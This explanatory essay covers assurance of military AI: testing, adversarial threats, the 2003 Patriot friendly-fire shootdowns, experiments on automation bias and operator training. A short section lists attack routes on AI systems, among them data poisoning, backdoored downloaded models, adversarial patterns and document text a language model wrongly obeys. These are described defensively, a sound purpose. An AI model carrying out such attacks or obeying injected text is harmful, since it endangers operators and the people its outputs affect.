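# Assurance of military AI: cybersecurity, operator training and the dispute over autonomous weapons

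## What assurance means for military AI

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use, and the work of keeping both current while the system is in service. Engineers have long produced it for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Armed forces now need it for AI, which they use to sort intelligence, plan logistics, advise commanders and steer uncrewed vehicles. An error in any of these tasks can kill the wrong people or leave a unit exposed, and the person relying on the output can seldom check it by inspecting the model.

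*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely from the US Defense Department's AI office, defines assurance as good enough reason to believe that a system will do its job within stated limits without posing unacceptable risks. The limits matter because test results for a drone navigating over farmland don't show how the same drone will perform over a city. The definition also allows for the fact that some risk always remains. Risk here combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and someone with the authority to do so must accept whatever risk the engineers could not remove.

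Engineers set out their reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For example, the claim might be that a model recognises armoured vehicles well enough to alert an image analyst, and the evidence might be its score on ten thousand photographs. The engineers then have to explain why that score predicts how the model will perform on pictures from a war. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats this argument as the weak point for the newest systems, because a test programme can satisfy every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether its results will hold on the battlefield.

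The evidence comes from several professions. Much of it comes from test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that measure how a system performs before and after it enters service. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* lists understanding and improving a system among the purposes of this work, along with showing that the system is safe and fit for use. An authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system, and it also weighs cost, schedule and military need. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are conditions that could cause unintended harm, and security specialists look for ways an enemy could cause harm deliberately. Lawyers check that the armed forces can use the system within the law of armed conflict. Instructors have to establish that users are competent, which includes knowing where the system fails and when to overrule it.

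In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Field trials matter because laboratory scores can mislead. In discussing how to choose metrics, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component or system may not reflect its performance in operation (CNAS, 2025). For example, a detector can score well on stored images but slow down the crew using it.

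These professions have traditionally worked separately, and Kapusta and colleagues describe a danger that both can miss. Authorised hackers examine a robot's software for familiar flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether a printed patch in the robot's field of view could make its vision model misread the scene and cause a dangerous manoeuvre, so the robot passes both reviews. Differences in vocabulary make this worse. Safety engineers talk of hazards and mishaps while security people talk of threats and exploits, so two offices can each be dealing with half of the same problem without realising it.

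### Why learned models are harder to assure

Programmers of ordinary software break each requirement for the whole system into smaller ones until each corresponds to code that a person wrote and a tester can check. They can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. If a targeting aid must never mark an ambulance, hand-written software contains a rule for this that an inspector can read, but a learned model does not. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and engineers generally cannot identify the weights that stop it from marking ambulances. The UK Ministry of Defence admits in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) that traceability is "often lost" at the level of detailed requirements. On certification, *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) says that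 existing safety frameworks assume deterministic systems and offer no way to reason about parts whose behaviour is "learned rather than specified".

More testing alone does not fill the gap. Even for ordinary software, testers don't try every input. They sort inputs into groups that should produce the same behaviour and try a few from each. This works as long as similar inputs produce similar outputs, which may not be true of a deep neural network. Kapusta and colleagues note that a small change to the input can change the output chaotically, and that typically no formal theory rules this out.

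Assurance is harder for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and a memory. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes new tasks for military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between two support areas, while another removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "reassign a unit", test only one, and learn nothing about the other.

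A system's behaviour also changes with conditions. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions under which testers have shown that it works acceptably, such as terrain, weather, sensors and types of target. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) contrasts civil aviation, where regulation keeps the domain nearly static, with war, where an enemy uses concealment and deception to mislead the system. Developers of self-driving cars can list weather, road classes and speeds, but Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the conditions of military command in a comparable way. For some military applications, only a few data samples exist. These are often secret, and a move to a new theatre can make them obsolete.

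Assurance evidence goes out of date as sensors wear out, the enemy fields new vehicles and engineers retrain the model. Sofia and colleagues give the example of a system that passes certification in 2025 and will need to carry models trained on 2040 data without repeating the whole process. The evidence for an agent can also go out of date without a software update. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a naval group's picture of its surroundings from one watch to the next. Its earlier inferences stay in the picture alongside the actual observations and influence what it does later, but because the software version has not changed, nothing triggers a new test. The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift the balance from assurance during development towards runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in service and correcting it when it strays from acceptable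 behaviour, for instance by switching to a backup.

### What an enemy can attack

A test score means less when someone is trying to make the system fail. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95 percent of a fair sample of images. Fog or a dirty lens will cause some failures by accident, but an enemy who works out which images the model gets wrong can present it with only those images.

Attackers can attack a military AI system in four places. The first is the training data, which data poisoning corrupts so that the model later misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular mark is in view. The second is the model itself, for example when someone hides a malicious function in a ready-made model that a contractor downloads and adapts. The third is the input the system receives in service. An adversarial input is deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. It might be a pattern on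 the side of a vehicle, or text in a document that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. The fourth is the surrounding network, where an intruder with a stolen password may be able to change an output on its way to the screen without touching the AI. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on data, model and inputs in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It reasonably leaves attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity, but a unit in the field has to withstand both kinds of attack.

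Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions. NIST knows of no comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, and cites mathematical results showing limits on what popular defences can achieve. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Defence ministries therefore rely on practices such as red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and secure by design, which means treating security as a requirement from the start of development and throughout service. In the United States, an official must also formally accept a system's security risk by granting an authority to operate before the system runs on a military network.

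The European Defence Agency's white paper, despite its emphasis on concealment, calls painting tanks pink to fool a model "a very remote concern" while autonomous vehicles still lack basic abilities such as driving from A to B across country without GPS. Leaving deception until later is fair for a research prototype but a poor approach for tools already on their way to commanders. In June 2026, as Richard and colleagues recount, the US Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name) launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

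### The operator as a safeguard

Agent Network is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides. Armed forces rely on that person to catch the model's errors, but people do this unevenly. They may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject sound advice because a machine gave it (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares these two tendencies at the US Military Academy and among the general public.

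Instructors aim for trust calibration, which means matching one's reliance on a system to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust counts as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trusting a good system because the screen looks professional doesn't meet this standard, since the operator is right only by luck. Experimenters typically test for calibration by making a system more or less trustworthy and measuring whether people's reliance changes accordingly.

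Calibration is harder to observe outside the laboratory. Approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit, so a commander who sees only the approval rate cannot tell which has happened. Richard and colleagues recommend that armed forces count rejections and record the reasons for them. They add that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline of performance. A successful attack changes that baseline, and the operator may have no sign of the change.

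### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers, purely illustrative, show why security and training belong together. Suppose a decision-support system labels vehicles in drone footage and an operator reviews every label. The rate of errors acted on equals the rate of model errors times the share that the operator fails to catch:

errors acted on = model error rate × (1 − share caught)

If a model gets 5 percent of labels wrong under normal conditions and the operator catches 60 percent of those errors, 2 percent of all labels are errors that get through (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02). Suppose an enemy attack then raises the error rate to 40 percent and makes the errors plausible, so the operator catches only 20 percent of them. Now 32 percent get through (0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32), and the operator acts on 320 wrong labels in every thousand, up from 20.

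The two effects multiply. If the attack had only raised the error rate, with the operator still catching 60 percent of errors, an error would have got through in 16 percent of cases. If it had only made the usual errors more plausible, the figure would have been 4 percent. This makes it hard to repair the damage by addressing only one effect. To get back to 2 percent through training alone, the operator would have to catch 95 percent of errors that an enemy designed to look right. Security alone would have to hold the error rate under attack to 2.5 percent, half the model's normal rate.

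The share of errors an operator catches also depends on training. People learn to recognize errors from the ones they have seen, so a course built on blurred images and odd camera angles prepares them for errors of that kind. If the course leaves out the red team's findings, the reassuring 60 percent applies only to a kind of error that the enemy has no reason to use.

The number of errors an operator catches means little without the number of correct outputs the operator rejects, because an operator can catch more errors by rejecting nearly everything. On an ordinary day, the model gets 950 of every 1,000 labels right. An operator wary enough to reject one in ten correct labels discards 95 of them, although the model made only 50 errors. If the output is a warning of an incoming missile, ignoring a true warning may do more harm than acting on a false one.

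### Advice and autonomous weapons

All of this applies to software that only gives advice. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Governments dispute its definition and how much human judgement the use of force requires, a contested standard usually called meaningful human control. Their main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Sofia and colleagues argue that international humanitarian law already requires such control, and that systems must therefore be engineered so that operators can intervene, override or abort in time.

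An advisory system can become autonomous in practice without any change to its software. Richard and colleagues argue that when an operator approves almost every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision. Whether the operator is in control then depends a good deal on how well they know the system's failures and on whether an enemy has tampered with what is on the screen.

Two questions remain to be considered against the accidents, experiments, rules and negotiations since 2003. The first is how much security and training each add to justified confidence in a military system, and where each falls short. The second is what happens to work on security and training when governments and companies argue over it as part of the dispute about autonomous weapons.

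## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and what they showed about training

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, in service since the early 1980s. A battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a small crew watches the results on displays in a van. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Programmers wrote the classification rules by hand, so Patriot involved no machine learning, but its crews, much like users of military AI now, were responsible for a fast machine whose output they could barely check.

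During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The system did well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and that none of those missiles harmed coalition forces.

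### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent it an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's two crew members.

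The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Tornado met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Firing doctrine and training was only one of the eight contributory factors the board listed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

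It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's study of human performance in the shootdowns, puts the time for the decision at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The British board puts it at a minute. Neither says when that time begins, so the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The difference matters for training because a minute is long enough to question a symbol, while ten seconds allows little more than a drilled response.

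Days later, a Patriot battery targeted a US F-16. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the aircraft as hostile. Nobody was at the console to question the identification. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board's public summary describes the incident in one sentence and does not give a cause.

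After the loss of the Tornado, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready, so commanders could check each target again before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. The system showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and instead picked up a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

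NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that military investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but that their public summary did not explain the misidentification. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks that this was unfair, that the board was judging with hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which procedures the soldiers broke.

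### What went wrong

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already given the Army evidence that the system misclassified targets, that software upgrades had not fully fixed this, and that operator training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors. An assurance case for Patriot would have depended on that assumption, but nobody had tested it and there was no evidence for it.

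The error rate depends heavily on whether the shootdowns are divided by sorties or by engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns come to roughly one in 20,000. But US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of those were friendly, which is 18 percent. Because enemy missiles were so rare, a system could classify friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still be wrong about many of the targets that crews fired on. US crews engaged only one target as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. Telling a crew that the system was nearly always right would have been accurate across all flights, but it would have badly misled them about how far to trust the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.

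Crews also lacked the data to correct a wrong label. The Tornado should have answered in an encrypted IFF mode. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture and could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The British board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen that picture. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

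The British board called this cut-off state "autonomous" operation. The term can mislead readers who know the debate about autonomous weapons, because people may still make every decision in a battery that is autonomous in this sense. An Army briefing after the war urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but the phrase may have meant batteries out of contact with headquarters.

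Patriot's automatic operating mode was a separate problem. It came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system designed to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley and his colleagues judged its logic too brittle for conventional air threats in the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot works, and the Army first told units not to use it. Apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 improved opinions of the mode. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

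Automatic mode played a direct part in the F-16 and F/A-18 incidents, but mistakes also happened when a human approved the shot. According to the British account, the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified target.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but on generic threats, with too little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The Army's own board criticised training built on "rote drills". According to the Army briefing, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had also "atrophied" during twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

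### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley argues that a more automated weapon needs more skilled operators. Someone who works a system by hand practises all day, but someone who supervises an automatic one may do little for hours, lose familiarity with the controls, and then have to step in on the cases the machine handles worst. The general who asked for the Army study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

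Drills prepare crews poorly for that minute, because a crew can pass a drill by completing the steps. Hawley wants trainees to work repeatedly through hard and ambiguous cases under expert instructors. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he cites research suggesting that operators need several years of full-time work to reach even journeyman level. After 1991, the Army had instead cut both training and the experience level of its crews. Its personnel system also moved people on before they became proficient.

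Events after 2003 support Hawley's diagnosis better than his proposed remedy. The Army developed new Patriot software to address many of the faults seen in Iraq, and Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the software's operational test. The crews completed their training events but did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still all too frequent in the test. His team later tried the more demanding training with soldiers from a Patriot unit. He calls the results positive on every criterion but gives no figures, so it is hard to know how many mistaken engagements such training would prevent. Units later acquired new training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

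Part of the reason was administrative. When an Army test exposed a fault in equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing it, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. When the test exposed a fault in training, the evaluator could tell the responsible commands but could not require them to respond, so training could stay the same even after a test had shown what crews were unable to do.

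By 2017 Hawley had become less hopeful. The Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and instructors showed trainees how to question the system's classifications, but the courses were not substantially longer. Crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when a test departed from its script. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

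### Aegis and Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces, and it too can fire without human input while a crew supervises. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to isolate the influence of the organisation. The Army's guidance favoured automatic engagement because ballistic missiles leave so little time to react. The Navy had several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on identifying a radar track, and they could do so by hand even with the system in an automatic setting. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to the unidentified contact.

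Crewing also differed. Patriot engagements depended heavily on two people in a van, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key crew positions. After 2003 the Army tried moving the decision to fire to a new battalion-level coordination centre, which Hawley likens to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. If so, the sailors failed to take in correct information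 from their system, whereas the soldiers who fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong classification from theirs.

The comparison is suggestive but has weak points. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show what the ship's crew had learned, and some of the Navy's wariness may have been a response to the disaster. Under the same manual, sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply were to assume that the contact was an enemy, which is close to the reasoning that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The systems also differed. Aegis crews could switch on separate automatic rules for querying, identifying and engaging targets, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it.

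A handful of disasters is too few to give an error rate for either service. But the comparison shows that the two services had quite different habits of trust in similar automation, so it is hard to blame the Army's habits on the technology alone. It also suggests that teaching crews to rely on their own judgement is a poor remedy when stress distorts that judgement.

### How far better training could have helped

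A Patriot crew practised in recognising false alarms might have held fire long enough for the system to reclassify the Tornado. But they would have had to do so while facing what looked like a missile aimed at them, without the codes or the air picture that could have justified the risk. A working transponder would have prevented the engagement regardless of their training. In the F-16 incident, nobody was reading the display, so skill at reading it was irrelevant. A rule against leaving the system unattended on automatic would have helped more.

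Training could have helped most in the F/A-18 case. A tactical director who had rehearsed with launchers on standby would have been more likely to remember that "ready" meant "fire". The design was also poor because it relied on operators remembering this. The Army later replaced it with a control called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as design problems and "not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. Much of Patriot's history fits this, since the broad criteria and the automatic mode were both in place before the crews of 2003 began operating it. But Weapon Safe was a change to a system already in service, and it did not reduce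 the need for training, because an operator who must consent to every shot still has to be able to tell a false track from a real one. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that design changes kept creating new training needs because they altered the procedures crews had to follow.

Human approval also takes time, which a crew facing ballistic missiles may not have. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more. In a mass attack, operators who check each target could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against such attacks requires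 a largely automatic system. But it objected to using one in a campaign with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it wanted the software, displays and training changed to give operators more control.

### Written rules and learned models

Because Patriot's rules were written by hand, investigators could read the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and report that they were too broad for Iraq. If the test results had reached instructors, they could have warned crews that an aircraft descending towards the battery with a transponder that wasn't working might be classified as a missile. A learned classifier has no such readable rules, so instructors have to teach from the failures testers happen to find, and retraining may replace those failures with others.

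Other parts of the Patriot experience carry over directly. Safeguard's logic suited the edge of space but failed in crowded airspace, as systems do when used outside their operational design domain, however they were built. Testers can miss this problem if they try a system only against its intended targets. In assessing Patriot tests from 2004 and 2005, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a battalion requires simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Operators also face the same difficulty with either kind of software. They see a label, have seconds or perhaps a minute to question it, and know that the labels have usually been right.

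A fault disabled the Tornado's transponder, and interference produced the false missile track that led to White's death. Nothing in the published findings suggests that an enemy caused either shootdown, but an enemy who could jam a transponder or create a false track could try to cause the same results on purpose.

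## Experiments on trust in AI advice and how forces train users

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had to work out afterwards why a crew had believed its display, but experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

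### An aircraft identification task in nine countries

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a short guide to its features. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In about eight in nine rounds, a "team member" offered its own identification after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change theirs. In the other rounds, the first answer stood. The experimenters chose at random whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

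Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured whether people changed their answers, and compared this with an index of AI background running from 0 to 1. The index combined a two-question quiz, how much a person had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and of AI applications. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those at the top of the index. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this interpretation, novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge know when to question it.

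The evidence is weakest for the experts. The 16 percent figure appears to be the prediction for someone who scores 1 on the index, but the highest actual score was 0.86. For that score, the published equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for novices. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the adviser was right about half the time. An appendix to the paper comes closer to measuring calibration by looking at people who had done poorly in practice and the times they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Among those with little AI background, about half of these switches were improvements, which is roughly what blind obedience to the advice would produce. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were improvements. The more knowledgeable people may have switched about as often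 as novices but judged better when to switch.

People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The best performers also took the AI's testing into account, switching in about 20 percent of rounds when the AI was well tested and 16 percent when it was not. The weakest performers switched at much the same rate either way. Everyone had the same five practice rounds, so this doesn't prove that more practice would make people more discerning, but it is a good reason to test whether it would.

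### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes how researchers repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes, age and sex, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers more often with well-tested advisers, human or AI, than with less-tested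 ones (8.5 percent of rounds compared with 4.6 percent). The public's rates were nearly the same for both, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. They rejected it in 44.4 percent of rounds, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. The paper interprets these rejections as algorithm aversion, but they are a poor measure of distrust. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would have received advice in about 524 easy rounds. The paper reports 516, so the researchers can hardly have dropped the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to change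 it.

The result on wrong advice is more reliable. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the public 52 percent, so cadets probably began the test rounds with more right answers that they could change after bad advice. They still changed them less often than the public did.

The paper cautiously credits West Point's teaching for the cadets' advantage, but the advantage could have other causes. People were not randomly assigned to become cadets, and the academy selects its students. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had experience with AI tools. Knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain the advantage, because AI background made no measurable difference in the adjusted comparison, although an adjustment that assumes a linear relationship could miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. The cadets may instead have been more used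 to relying on their own judgement.

### Experiments that change the training

Both experiments measured how people respond to advice, but neither varied their training. To find out whether a course works, an experimenter has to train some people and not others, then give both groups the same unreliable system. Hawley's trial of more demanding training for Patriot soldiers did change the training, but he published no figures.

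*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment in simulated urban search and rescue in which people and a robot did structured exercises meant to help them learn from each other. The people came to understand the robot better, but the team did not necessarily perform better. A training course can therefore raise scores on a written exam without making the unit better at its job.

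Maathuis and Cools built a computer model of such a partnership, with no human participants. It tracks how much authority an AI receives while it and a planner assess whether an attack on a city's air defences would cause disproportionate civilian harm. In simplified form, the rule is:

change in AI authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start of the scenario, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the change is positive (0.18) and the AI gains authority. For about half an hour the planner and the AI learn from each other. Then trust collapses, the AI abruptly loses its authority, and the assessment turns unfavourable. This outcome depends on the equations and weights that Maathuis and Cools chose, so it is not evidence of how real planners behave. It does suggest that instructors could rehearse taking back work from an AI at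 short notice.

### How instructors can teach calibration

Instructors can start by showing trainees how the system fails. Testers collect wrong outputs, including some from the edges of the operational design domain, and instructors mix these with correct ones. The trainee accepts or rejects each output, then learns whether it was correct and, if it was wrong, looks for the clue that could have revealed the error. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator with a good system sees few failures in ordinary work, so the course has to supply them, including the kind an enemy would cause deliberately.

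If half the AI outputs shown in a course are wrong, trainees may learn to distrust a system that errs only once in twenty outputs. An instructor can include many failures at first, to teach trainees what they look like, and then reduce them to a realistic rate. The final score has to count correct outputs that trainees rejected, as well as errors they missed.

Trainees also need to practise without the AI, because someone who can't do the task has no grounds for overruling the machine. They work unaided until they reach a set standard. They then train with the AI, but give their own answer before seeing its advice, as in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Unaided sessions have to continue after the course, since skills fade when a machine does the work.

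Trainees may also misjudge how often they are right, and feedback on confidence addresses this. They say how sure they are of each judgement, and the instructor later compares this with their accuracy. A trainee who is 90 percent sure of each of 50 vehicle labels but gets only 35 right, or 70 percent, is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The instructor can do the same for the trainee's confidence in the AI, separating daylight from dusk or familiar vehicles from new ones, since an overall average could hide the conditions in which the AI does badly.

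Participants in both aircraft experiments got feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared. They had no chance to learn how reliable the adviser was, so the results mostly reflect the attitudes they brought with them. Operators who have spent weeks comparing a system's advice with the truth might behave quite differently.

### Operators as dog handlers

Future operators can also take part while engineers are still training the model. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) bases its approach on this idea, proposing that soldiers work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long familiarity when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this kind of familiarity matters more for trust than a technical explanation of each decision.

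Under Wood's proposal, the handler learns what data the engineers use, watches the model make mistakes, sees how the engineers correct them, and tries to trick or break the model. In the field, the handler decides whether the law and the circumstances allow the model's use, can halt a strike that a commander has ordered, and bears responsibility for the result. After a mission, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has some say in how they retrain the model.

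Wood compares a hunting retriever with a guide dog. Both will probably fetch an object when told to, but the retriever bolts after it, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Similarly, two models could get the same score on a test but behave very differently in ways the score doesn't measure. Someone who had watched their training would be more likely to know this than someone who saw only the score.

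The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood acknowledges. A fault in one model can spread across a network of vehicles, while one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, but an AI may make them because of jamming or poisoned data, so its handler has to watch for different signs. Attachment to the machine is also a risk. Wood recounts how a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As one remedy, he suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to another machine, so that the handler can accept losing the vehicle.

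Frequent updates are a harder problem. A dog's habits change gradually and in front of its handler, but engineers can replace a model overnight. The new version may be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. Wood values a handler's well-trained gut feeling as a quick check in combat, but after an update that feeling may be based on how the old version behaved. Giving handlers a say in retraining helps only if they also have time with the new version before it enters service. At a minimum, they need to see the cases where the two versions give different results, and a large update might require repeating much of the original training. These steps would delay updates, which is a disadvantage when the enemy is adapting too.

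The approach is also hard to apply to commercial models, since the soldiers who use them were not there when a company trained them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for chatbots and other generative AI, launched in December 2025 with only a military version of Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Someone who had learned Gemini's weaknesses then had two more models to learn. Wood's proposal suits a small crew with a dedicated system much better.

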